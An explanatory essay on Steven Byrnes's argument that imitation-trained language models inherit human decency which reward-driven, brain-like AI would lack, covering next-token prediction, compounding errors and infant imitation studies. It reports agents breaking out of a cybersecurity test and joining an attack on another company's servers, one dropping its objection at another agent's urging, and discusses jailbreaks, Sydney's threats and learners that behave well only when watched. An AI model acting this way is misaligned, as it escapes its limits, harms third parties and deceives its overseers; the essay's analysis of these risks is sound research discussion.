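# Do imitation-first AI systems inherit alignment properties that brain-like learners would lack?

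## What is being compared, and what is the argument?

A machine can learn its behaviour in two different ways. In imitative learning, developers train a system to predict what a person would do in a given situation, and the system then does what it predicted. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and learns to favour actions that score well. Most of the behaviour of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude comes from imitation, although reinforcement learning plays a growing part. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, learned to play through reinforcement learning.

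Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this difference matters a great deal. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that today's language models have acquired much of ordinary human decency along with human skills. He argues that a future machine that learned from reward, as he believes brains do, would have none of that decency unless someone designed a reward to produce it.

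### Two kinds of learner

An imitation-first system is an AI whose behaviour comes mainly from training to predict recorded human behaviour. Language models are the standard case. Developers collect a very large body of text, show a neural network the start of a passage, and have it assign a probability to each fragment that might come next. They compare these predictions with the actual next fragment and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the right fragment gets a slightly higher probability next time. This first stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. To generate text, a program picks a fragment from the base model's predictions, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. This turns predictions into actions even though nothing rewarded the network for copying anyone, which is why Byrnes speaks of a magical transmutation of observations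 into behaviour.

Given the start of a recipe or a quarrel, a base model will continue it more or less as it began. Later training stages, called post-training, turn the model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model receives reward for answers that network rates highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the result, for instance by running tests on code.

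Byrnes argues that post-training mostly selects among behaviours learned in pretraining. In his half-invented example, a network produces a hard mathematical proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after RLHF and 30 per cent after RLVR. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten between the first and last figures, or about 95 per cent (Byrnes says 99). This seems a reasonable way to apportion credit for skill, but it is less reliable for character, because the last two or three factors of ten could still determine which of several human-like patterns of behaviour a user sees. A reader made roughly this point in reply to Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, and attributed models' good behaviour mostly to post-training.

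A brain-like learner, human or artificial, also learns a model of the world by prediction, but it chooses its actions by reinforcement learning and planning rather than treating its predictions as actions. The reward function is the rule that scores what happens to it. AlphaZero's reward function gave +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Byrnes points out that if you swap the two signs, the same program gets better and better at losing.

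Rewards arrive too late to help with the decision that led to them. So the agent also learns a value function, an estimate of how much reward lies ahead, and uses it to compare plans. For example, someone who has never felt an addictive drug's reward can still refuse the drug for fear of getting hooked, because they have a learned estimate of where it leads. To make a decision, one component (the "actor") proposes plans, the world model predicts where each plan leads, and the value function (the "critic") rates the results. The agent carries out the plan with the best rating, the reward function scores what really happened, and the agent corrects its estimates. This is called model-based actor-critic reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work out unfamiliar problems and run large projects as people do, to come from a version of this method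 that nobody has invented yet. He thinks it will be more like MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a model it has learned, than like a language model.

Suppose a cashier gives a customer thirty pounds too much in change. If the customer is a language model, it has learned from many human accounts of such moments. In many of them the customer points out the mistake, and in some the customer keeps quiet. The model's behaviour follows that mixture, with post-training pushing it towards honesty. A brain-like learner may also know that most customers would speak up and that the cashier may have to cover the loss, but it uses these facts to plan. If its reward function counts only money, it will keep the thirty pounds when nobody is looking and return them when the manager is watching. If its reward function also makes the cashier's distress unpleasant in itself, it may return the money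 either way. On Byrnes's account, most people are brain-like learners whose reward function includes something of that kind.

### Byrnes's picture of the brain

Byrnes places the human reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are part of what he calls the steering subsystem. This subsystem takes up less than a tenth of the brain. The rest is the learning subsystem, which consists of the cortex and striatum (about 80 per cent of the brain's volume) and the cerebellum (about 10 per cent). *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) proposes that these regions produce useless output at first and become useful only through experience, much as a neural network starts from random weights. On this view, the genes supply the learning rules and the large-scale wiring, but not the content.

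The steering part comes with its content built in. It contains circuits for shivering and vomiting, it has crude senses of its own, and when the body is short of food it starts to reward the cortex for getting some. Byrnes's example in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) is the human and the squirrel, whose cortices run vaguely similar learning algorithms. The human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts, and the two animals learn very different things. (He admits that this is oversimplified.)

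People feel shame before colleagues and worry about debts, even though a hardwired circuit has no concept of a colleague or a debt. To explain this, Byrnes proposes learned predictors called "Thought Assessors", probably in the striatum. Each one learns which patterns of thought tend to come just before a particular reaction of the steering part, such as crying or goosebumps. After enough experience, a thought about an unpaid loan can set off a reaction that evolved for simpler troubles.

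A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory a "remarkable synthesis" of the neuroscience literature, though one "far from validated in its details". The best supporting evidence comes from counts of cell types. Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who work on brain cell atlases, report in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) that deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neurons, while the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but repeat a few types. They adopt the learning and steering division to explain this pattern and call the steering part the organism's reward function. The pattern fits the theory, but it does not show that the cortex starts without knowledge, because inborn knowledge could be stored in the wiring between cells of the same type.

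Byrnes himself thinks that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, as would the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. When a reader asked why neuroscientists think the brain works by reinforcement learning, Byrnes replied that the claim was "definitely controversial", partly because people define the term differently. His argument about AI can still hold if he is wrong about some of the anatomy, but it requires that people choose their actions by reward, in some broad sense, and that their kindness comes from something innate in what they find rewarding.

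### What counts as an alignment property

An alignment property here means honest and considerate behaviour that does not turn into betrayal when circumstances change. Good conduct alone is not enough, since the learner who returns the change only when the manager is watching also behaves well. Byrnes distinguishes nice behaviour that stays nice from nice behaviour that lasts only until there is an opportunity for betrayal, and the two look the same in ordinary testing. Anyone who says a system has an alignment property is therefore predicting what it will do in situations that nobody has yet tried.

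In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador distinguishes between knowing that an action is harmful and caring about it. A system knows if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. Zador applies these definitions to an incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then dropped the objection when another agent urged it on. In Zador's sense, the agent knew the action was harmful but did not care. Agents like these are trained both on human text and by reinforcement learning, so the episode alone does not show which of the two allowed the behaviour. It does show that training on human text does not guarantee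 that a system will care about harm it recognises.

Obeying instructions is different from being considerate. A considerate assistant would refuse to help its owner defraud a pensioner, even if instructed to. Byrnes separates the two in his list of drives that a programmer might try to build in. Most people have the social instincts behind guilt, loyalty and love, but nobody has a drive to do whatever their supervisor wants, and he adds that no one knows how to implement such a drive. If language models have inherited something from people, it should resemble an ordinary decent person's conscience, lapses included, more than perfect obedience.

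### The argument in five premises

The argument draws on several of Byrnes's essays, and it is easier to test in pieces.

1. Language models act as they do mostly because people act so. Ask why a model produced a particular clever sentence, and Byrnes's answer is that a person would have written something like it in that context.
2. Human imitation rests on reward. To predict another person's words is to forecast sounds, while to speak them is to send commands to the larynx, and no simple translation leads from one to the other. People copy when they want to. They may even avoid skateboarding because someone they despise has taken it up.
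3. Observation alone gives a learner no concern for people. A hunter can understand very well what an animal wants and kill it all the same.
4. Human concern comes from social drives, the parts of the reward function that make other people's welfare or approval rewarding in itself.
5. Nobody yet knows how to write such drives into a machine. A penalty for lying, for example, can only take effect when someone catches the lie, so it amounts to a penalty for getting caught.

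The case for optimism about language models depends on the first premise and on the assumption that kindness in human writing is usually sincere rather than part of a scheme. Byrnes thinks this is true of internet text, and that a model trained on it acquires the same high proportion of sincere kindness.

The second premise bears on machines only indirectly, by answering the objection that children watch the people around them and mostly turn out decent, so an AI that watched people could too. If children copy only because something in them makes copying rewarding, their decency depends on a trait that the AI might not have.

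The pessimistic part of the argument rests on premises three to five, but it needs one more step, because an agent with no concern for people might still leave them alone. Byrnes supplies that step in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence). Reinforcement learning and planning search for whatever actions best achieve an objective. When lying or manipulation would help, a strong enough search will find them, and an agent without social drives has no reason of its own to hold back. This is a claim about what happens by default. The fourth premise also offers some hope, because it makes people appear to be proof that a reward function can produce an agent that is not ruthless, as Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design*.

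### Who disagrees with whom

Byrnes is still worried about AI despite the argument. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), he describes the same danger he has worked on since 2019, a learning algorithm like the cortex's that is different from language models and more powerful. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, want to build agents that learn from their own experience, and Sutton has co-founded the company Oak Lab to do it, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

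Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic than Byrnes. He co-wrote a 2025 book subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* and, for its anniversary, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) with Nate Soares and Duncan Sabien. As Byrnes reads him, Yudkowsky expects designers to influence an AI's desires only indirectly, as evolution influenced ours, whereas Byrnes expects programmers to write the reward function themselves.

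Others expect language models to stay human-like as they grow more capable. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay argued that a model that starts by imitating humans might learn to pursue goals over long periods and still have human-like goals. The commenter added that people invent things by pursuing goals, and their social instincts keep them from being ruthless about it, so perhaps a good enough imitator could learn both the inventing and the restraint.

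## How does learning to predict people become acting like them?

Byrnes's first premise is that language models act as they do mostly because people act that way. This depends on the model's predictions of text becoming its actions. The arithmetic is simple, and one invented example, a set of stories about a lost wallet, can illustrate it.

### From a forecast to an action

The fragments that a language model predicts, called tokens, are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", and less to "your" and "that".

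In pretraining, the right answer is the next token in the text. The training program computes the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the next word is "all", the loss for the model above is 0.82 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the model had given "all" a probability of only 0.01, the loss would have been 4.6 nats. The program averages the loss over a long stretch of text and adjusts the weights to lower that average. At each position, it gives the model the real text so far, even if the model would have written something different. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing.

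Now suppose that the training data contain 100 stories in which somebody finds a lost wallet. In 90 of them the finder returns it, and in 10 the finder keeps it. To keep things simple, treat each outcome as a single token. If the model gives "returns" the probability q, its average loss over the 100 stories is

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to "returns" | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
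| 50% | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.362 |
| 90% | 0.325 |
| 99% | 0.470 |
| 100% | infinite |

The average loss is lowest when 0.9/q equals 0.1/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.9. A model that is nearly certain everyone is honest does worse than one that allows for a few thieves, because its loss on each theft is 4.6 nats. The remaining 0.325 nats is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that no predictor can remove with this information alone.

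The same holds for any number of possible tokens. Write p for a token's frequency in the data and q for the probability the model gives it. The average loss exceeds the entropy by the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, that sum is at least the total of the p values minus the total of the q values, which is 1 − 1 = 0. It is zero only when q equals p for every token, so the loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the data's.

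So far the model has only produced probabilities. A program turns them into text by drawing each token at random according to its probability. If a new story begins with someone finding a wallet, the ideal model's finder returns it 90 times in 100. The text can also describe an assistant with an email account, and the surrounding software can carry out any command in the model's output. If the assistant finds somebody's lost property and the sampled text contains a command to email the owner, the software sends the email, turning the prediction into an action.

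Developers can change the 90 per cent figure without further training by dividing the model's scores by a number, the temperature, before the softmax, as Jurafsky and Martin describe. At a temperature of 0.5, the finder returns the wallet 98.8 per cent of the time, and this figure approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero. At a temperature of 2, it drops to 75 per cent. A low temperature can therefore make a model more reliably honest than the people in its data, but it would also make bad conduct more reliable wherever most people in the data behave badly.

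Real models come fairly close to this ideal, at least on short questions. When a model is well calibrated, answers it gives 90 per cent probability are right about 90 per cent of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that calibration follows naturally from the cross-entropy loss, and reproduces OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. Post-trained models can be less well calibrated, since reinforcement learning has a different objective.

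The forecast also depends on the circumstances. Suppose that 50 of the stories take place on a crowded street, where 49 finders return the wallet, and 50 on an empty one, where 41 do. A model that takes the setting into account assigns a 98 per cent probability to the wallet's return on the crowded street and 82 per cent on the empty one, and its average loss falls from 0.325 to 0.285. Training thus pushes the model to reproduce the human habit of behaving better when others are present. If an alignment property means good conduct that persists when circumstances change, imitation can pass on only as much of it as people have.

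### The same stories in a brain-like learner

A brain-like learner can read the same 100 stories and reach the same 90 per cent. But when it finds a wallet itself, it uses what it knows about people only to plan, as in the case of the cashier's thirty pounds. If its rewards have only ever tracked money, it will keep the wallet whenever it expects to get away with it, and its forecasts about other people will stay as accurate as before.

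Why couldn't a brain simply use its forecast as its action? Byrnes's answer is his second premise, that a brain forecasts sights and sounds but acts by sending commands to muscles. A language model reads and writes tokens from one list, so a forecast of the next token is already something it can output. But a perfect forecast of how a hand will look as it gives back a wallet contains no command for any muscle. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes mentions an exercise in which Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt show a frame from a film and ask which actions the people in it are performing. The picture doesn't come with the answer attached. (Children do manage to turn what they see into movements, and psychologists have competing accounts of how.)

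Engineers face the same gap when they build robots. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method of imitation learning, trains a network to predict an expert's actions from what the expert observed. To clone a driver, engineers need a record of how the driver turned the wheel as well as film of the road. Text is unusual because the writer's output and the reader's input are the same string of characters. The transmutation that Byrnes calls magical therefore depends partly on the format of the data, as well as on the algorithm.

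One objection is that a future brain-like AI might also read and write text, so its designers could use its text predictions as actions. Byrnes doubts that this would help. In his example, Alice hears Bob make an odd remark. She needn't start making it herself, and may ask him what he is talking about. She can also usefully think "Bob would say X here", but Byrnes counts that as prediction. Imitative learning would be more like a module in Alice's brain that made her say X whenever she was in the situation where Bob had said it. Byrnes expects that such a module would interfere with her learning.

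His correspondent in that discussion thought this picture made imitation too much of a reflex. He or she argued that training on miscellaneous computer code makes language models better at quite different tasks, so they must learn more than a list of remarks to repeat. This seems right about language models, and Byrnes himself credits them with deep knowledge. But it doesn't undo his distinction, because even very general learning becomes behaviour without a separate step of deciding whether to adopt it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes calls true imitative learning impossible in humans and animals, a much stronger claim than the contrast between sounds and muscle commands can support by itself.

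### Is "imitation" the right word?

Yudkowsky thinks "imitator" is the wrong word for a GPT. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the page chose two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that predicts the page has to find the factors from the product, which is far harder when the numbers are large.

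Ordinary text contains milder cases of the same thing. A model predicting a scientist's report has to foresee a result that the scientist simply observed. A person may spend an hour on the lines of a rap battle, but the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of internal steps (Yudkowsky supposes about 200 for GPT-4). People make slips without trying, but predicting a slip requires knowing the person well enough to tell which one is coming. The wallet arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's argument here, because the loss is lowest when the model predicts the true distribution given everything the text implies. For the list of primes, that means putting 100 per cent on the correct factor. So in many places, training pushes the model towards abilities that the writers did not have.

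Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if such a system thought as people do. He compares it to an actress who has worked out exactly which mistakes someone will make and performs them on stage. She doesn't have to be prone to those mistakes herself.

His readers disagreed about how much this proves. One complained that the essay argues for a modest claim, that the training task is prediction, but then concludes with a bolder one, that the trained system is a predictor and not an imitator. Another defended the modest claim as the important one, because it refutes the idea that models trained on human text can't exceed human ability. A third remarked that chess and computing the digits of pi are also tasks that continue past human level. A fourth, commenting on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, preferred the word "simulator", which the pseudonymous writer janus uses for a predictive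 model that can generate whole sequences when a program samples from it repeatedly.

The first complaint seems fair, since a description of the training task doesn't settle what the training produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, people are predictors too, of what they will sense next. But this parallel leaves out the difference Byrnes cares about, which is that people don't automatically say the words they expect to hear.

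Byrnes's reply to Yudkowsky, in a footnote to *Foom & Doom 2*, rests on that difference. He thinks Yudkowsky has human prediction in mind, in which someone expects a thing and then decides separately what to do about it. An actress who predicts this way could have plans of her own. Pretraining includes no such separate decision, and an actress whose own plans changed her lines would get a higher loss.

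This is a good answer to the worry about hidden motives, although it can't rule out a model that has them and still imitates faithfully all through training. It is a weaker answer to the worry about inner workings. Pretraining checks the model's predictions only on the kind of text it trains on, and two very different mechanisms could make the same predictions there but different ones elsewhere. Byrnes accepts much of this. He says it would also be wrong to think that a trained model behaves just like a human, and he cites jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and the death threats made by Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. "Imitation" is a reasonable word for what a pretrained model does on text like its training data, but experiments are needed to find out how far the word applies elsewhere.

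### The people in the data

A model imitates people as they appear in writing. Jurafsky and Martin report that large training collections include web pages, books, academic papers, patents, news, computer code, social media and even film subtitles. Much of the conduct in this material never happened. For example, a model that continues a novel about a murder has to be able to write the murder, even though the novelist didn't commit one. Some of the other material is actual fraud, propaganda and abuse.

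A model can't get a low loss if it leaves these parts out, because it has to give some probability to everything that occurs in the data. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as a measure of coverage for this reason. The table above shows the extreme case, in which a model that gives theft zero probability has an infinite loss if theft occurs even once in the data.

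Developers filter the data before training, with mixed results. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the programs that detect toxic text flag harmless writing in African American English. Models trained on the filtered text are somewhat less toxic, but also worse at recognising toxicity. A model that has never read about a kind of cruelty can hardly warn anyone about it, so a perfectly clean data set might not produce the most considerate assistant.

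The 90 per cent in the wallet example could also arise in two ways. Every finder might return a wallet nine times out of ten, or 90 of the 100 finders might always return one and the other 10 never. With one wallet per story, the data look the same either way. The difference matters if the model writes that a finder kept one wallet and the same finder then comes across another. If every finder is honest nine times out of ten, the best estimate of the chance that they return the second wallet is still 90 per cent. If finders divide into the two groups, it is close to zero, because keeping the first wallet places the finder in the group that never returns them.

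Real people are somewhere in between, so an ideal predictor will sometimes draw a bad character by chance and stay in character, even though it has made no prediction error. This consistency can also help developers. Companies place hidden text, called a system prompt, before the user's words. Jurafsky and Martin quote from the 1,700-word system prompt for Claude Opus 4, which describes Claude as caring about people's well-being. Such a description makes kind continuations more likely from a model that has learned from people. Byrnes's optimism about pretrained models also depends on a character who has been kind so far staying kind.

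### How small errors grow

An ideal predictor would make only the mistakes that people make. Real models also make other mistakes, and when they generate text, these become part of the input for predicting later words. Pretraining doesn't train models for this because it uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word from earlier words in the data rather than from its own output.

Robotics researchers knew long before chatbots that an imitator's errors can compound. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that an imitator's own actions determine which situations it meets next. A network that learned from a careful driver has seen very few examples of a car near the edge of the road. When it drifts a little, the view becomes slightly unfamiliar, so it steers slightly worse and drifts further. Ross and Bagnell showed that if the imitator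 errs with probability ε in the situations the expert would meet, the expected number of errors over T steps can be as high as T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses a learner that never recovers from an error to explain why losses can grow with the square of a task's length. If the learner has a probability ε of making its first error at each step, the chance that this error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and it then loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps of a T-step task. With one error in a thousand steps, it loses on average 4.9 steps of a 100-step task and 18.8 of a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A learner that recovered immediately would lose 0.1 and 0.2. Ross and Bagnell proposed letting the learner take over from the expert gradually, over several rounds of practice, so that it also trained on situations its own actions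 had led to. They tried this on a kart-racing game and on Mario Bros.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that next-token prediction in language models is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, and that the quadratic growth can be avoided with this loss. This is because the losses on successive tokens add up to −ln of the probability of the whole sequence, so a model that minimises them is fitting entire sequences. If the total reward for a task has a fixed limit and the network can represent the expert exactly, the imitation need not get worse as the task gets longer.

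The second condition is hard to meet when the "expert" is everyone who has written on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop it in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and find that the problem returns. In the worst case, any method that adds up losses token by token does worse than the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that even a model with a small cross-entropy can, in the worst case, go badly wrong over a long generation. Typical behaviour may be much better, but these results are a reason not to infer from good short answers that a model will act like a person over a long task.

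Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, a model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn.

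The researchers then rewrote the models' histories so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors a model's history contained, the more the model made at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training, because a network that has learned to continue text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

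The effect largely disappeared in models that reason in writing before they answer. Among 2025 models, GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, could carry out 432. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) repeats two findings in its account of the field, that self-conditioning doesn't depend on model size and that reasoning removes it. Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, so the kind of training that Byrnes trusts less seems to have fixed a weakness of imitation.

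Sinha and colleagues tested models on sums, and their result may not apply to conduct. But the example of the finder who has kept one wallet suggests that it could. Once a model has lied to a user, the lie is part of the text it is continuing, and in human writing people who have lied once often lie again to cover it up.

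## How does a child turn an action it sees into one of its own?

A language model can output its prediction directly, but a child who sees someone smile has to turn a pattern of light into commands to the muscles of its own face, which it has never seen. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem, and it also arises for spoken words.

Some actions are easier to match because babies can see their own hands and hear their own voices, so they can compare an attempt with the original. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* calls such actions perceptually transparent. Babies can't see their own facial expressions without a mirror, and a baby a few days old has had little chance to learn which muscles produce an expression it sees. Researchers who want to know whether the link between seeing an action and doing it is inborn therefore usually test faces.

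The answer matters for Byrnes's second premise, that human imitation rests on reward. If babies are born with a mechanism that turns actions they see into matching movements, people have something a little like a language model's automatic imitation. If babies have to learn the match, we need to know whether they learn it from reward.

### Do newborns copy faces?

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget watched his own children and concluded that infants learn to copy facial expressions, and can't do it until the end of their first year. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two or three weeks old already did it. When an adult stuck out their tongue, pushed out their lips or opened their mouth, the babies tended to respond with the same gesture. Meltzoff and Moore also reported that babies copied hand movements. Their first experiment had only six babies. Meltzoff later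 reported the effect in a baby 42 minutes old. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Imitation*, he and Moore concluded that imitation is innate and unique to humans.

Other laboratories had mixed results. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes Moshe Anisfeld's review of 26 experiments, which included 76 tests of particular gestures. Babies copied the gesture in 28 of those tests. They copied tongue protrusion most often, in 12 of 23 tests, but mouth opening in only 3 of 16.

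Newborns also move their mouths for other reasons. They make mouthing movements when they smell their mother's milk, according to *Testing the arousal hypothesis of neonatal imitation in infant rhesus macaques*, and the psychologist Susan Jones found that music can make young babies stick out their tongues. So a baby who copies an adult sticking out their tongue may just be excited by the sight. To rule this out, researchers have to show that babies stick out their tongues more often when they see an adult do it than when they see other things that interest them just as much.

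Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, recruited 106 babies and tested them at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. At each visit, an experimenter presented eleven things for a minute each. Nine were human gestures or sounds, such as a happy face, a pointing finger and "mmm". The other two were a spoon that poked out of a tube like a tongue and a box that opened like a mouth. If babies imitate, they should produce a gesture more often when they see it than when they see any of the other ten things, which served as controls.

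The babies didn't do this for any of the nine gestures. Tongue protrusion came closest, as they put out their tongues more when shown a tongue than when shown seven of the controls, but not significantly more than when shown an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. Oostenbroek and colleagues could also reproduce the classic finding in their own data by comparing the tongue only with the open mouth, a common control in earlier studies. The babies then appeared to imitate at one week and at nine weeks. With the happy face as the only control, there was no significant effect at any age.

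Thirteen researchers who believe in newborn imitation replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* (Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues, 2018). They list eleven flaws in the design, some of which seem serious. Eleven demonstrations in eleven minutes is a lot for a newborn, and only 25 of the 106 babies completed every test. The babies saw each gesture for at most 30 seconds. Newborns also can't yet make an "ee" sound or click their tongues, so nobody should expect them to copy those.

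Meltzoff and colleagues then reanalysed the raw data, comparing babies' responses to the tongue gesture with their average response to its ten controls rather than with their response to each control. The babies put out their tongues more for the tongue gesture at all four ages, by between 0.24 and 0.40 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The team also objected to requiring a stronger response to a gesture than to every control. If the effect is real and each comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, about eight of the ten should succeed. All ten would succeed only 11 per cent of the time if the comparisons were independent.

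This is a fair criticism, but comparing the tongue with an average is a poor test of imitation. Suppose that babies put out their tongues simply because certain lively faces excite them. In a made-up example, they do it 0.6 times in 15 seconds when they see a tongue, an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face, and 0.3 times for each of the other seven controls. The average for the ten controls is then 0.39, well below the 0.6 for the tongue, even though no baby is imitating anything. Oostenbroek and colleagues admit that this explanation is also incomplete, because the experimenter's face moved when she made the three sounds too, and the babies didn't respond to those in the same way. The data seem to fit a weak tendency to copy tongues about as well as they fit excitement at certain faces.

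Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, pooled 336 results from 26 papers. All seven researchers had worked on the 2016 study, but they found a sizeable average effect in favour of imitation, 0.68 standard deviations. The results varied widely, though, and none of thirteen methodological features that earlier reviewers had blamed could explain the variation, including the length of the demonstration, which Anisfeld had thought crucial. Results did differ by research group. Six of the sixteen groups consistently found imitation, and the others did not. The least precise studies also tended to report the largest effects, as one would expect if researchers often left small, unsuccessful studies unpublished.

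Davis and colleagues give an example of how a laboratory's procedure could make babies appear to imitate. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, reported that 42 babies no more than three days old copied movements of the tongue, head and fingers. The experimenters had no fixed rule for when to stop demonstrating, and the average demonstration lasted from 192 seconds for one gesture to 359 seconds for another. An experimenter who tends to stop just after a baby makes the right movement will unintentionally record too many matches.

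Researchers from both camps have been planning a joint experiment through ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories. According to ManyBabies' *MB6 Team Meetings*, they planned in 2023 to demonstrate two very different gestures, tongue protrusion and a sequence of finger movements, and use each as the control for the other. One participant objected that if seeing tongue protrusion excited infants, they might move their tongues more and their fingers less, which would look like imitation of both gestures. Mark Nielsen, who had worked on the 2016 study, answered that they should first establish whether there was any effect and explain it later. There is no result yet, and Richmond, Parrett and colleagues still called the study "upcoming" in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation but not Facial Mimicry* (May 2026).

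A much smaller project, *Neonatal mimicry of caregivers at home*, had parents make faces at their babies in front of a webcam. It tested 17 babies and found moderate evidence against the idea that they copy a parent sticking out their tongue. The results didn't clearly show whether they copy a parent opening their mouth.

On this evidence, newborns probably have no general ability to copy what they see, though they may have a weak tendency to copy tongue movements. Even if that tendency is real, later social behaviour doesn't seem to depend on it. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) followed up 71 of the babies from the 2016 study and found that their newborn imitation scores did not predict how they later behaved with people. Clearer copying of faces appears only once babies have had plenty of time to learn. Recordings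 from facial muscles show some mimicry at four months, and *The development of play face mimicry* found reliable mimicry of happy expressions at about seven months, or five if the face came with a matching sound.

### Inborn matching or learned links?

Meltzoff and Moore think babies are born with a common code for how an action looks and how it feels to perform, a theory they call active intermodal matching. A baby who sees a tongue come out registers something like "tongue out", feels that its own tongue is still in, and moves it until what it feels matches what it saw. Meltzoff and colleagues report that babies in earlier experiments got closer to the gesture over several attempts, which fits the theory.

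Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks that babies start with no such code. In *Imitation* (2016), she took the Oostenbroek result as evidence that people learn to imitate. In her theory, associative sequence learning, the connection between the sight of an action and the command to perform it grows stronger whenever the two occur together, much as a dog comes to connect a bell with food. When a baby smiles and its father smiles back, the command for a smile and the sight of one occur together, and after enough repetitions the sight alone activates the command. Babies also get such pairings from mirrors and from watching their own hands. To copy something longer, such as a dance, a learner watches a series of familiar movements and performs the matching ones in the same order.

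If Heyes is right, the same process could just as well connect actions that don't match. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* gives the hypothetical example of a girl whose carers always respond to her hand movements by moving their feet. She would grow up with a brain that prepared her hands to move whenever she saw somebody's feet move.

Catmur, Walsh and Heyes did something similar with adults in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System* (2007). They wanted to know where mirror neurons get their properties. These cells, discovered in macaque monkeys, fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. Some theorists regard them as the inborn link between seeing and doing. To look for a similar response in people, Catmur and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the motor cortex, which made the participants' hand muscles twitch.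 At first, watching an index finger move mainly affected the muscle that moves the index finger, and watching a little finger move mainly affected the muscle that moves the little finger. The participants then practised moving their index finger while watching a little finger move, and the other way round. After this "counter-mirror" training, the pattern reversed.

Participants who practise matching movements don't show such a change, according to *Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation*. Both kinds of training involve plenty of watching and moving, so the reversal must come from the unusual pairing. Movements can also become linked to things that aren't actions. In *fMRI Evidence of ‘Mirror’ Responses to Geometric Shapes*, people learned to make a different hand movement for each of four coloured shapes, such as a red square. Brain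 scans afterwards showed mirror-like responses to the shapes.

These experiments show that experience can build such links and even reverse them. They can't show that newborns lack them, because training could overwrite an inborn link as well as a learned one. They also measured brain and muscle activity, and a person whose muscle is ready to move may still not copy anyone.

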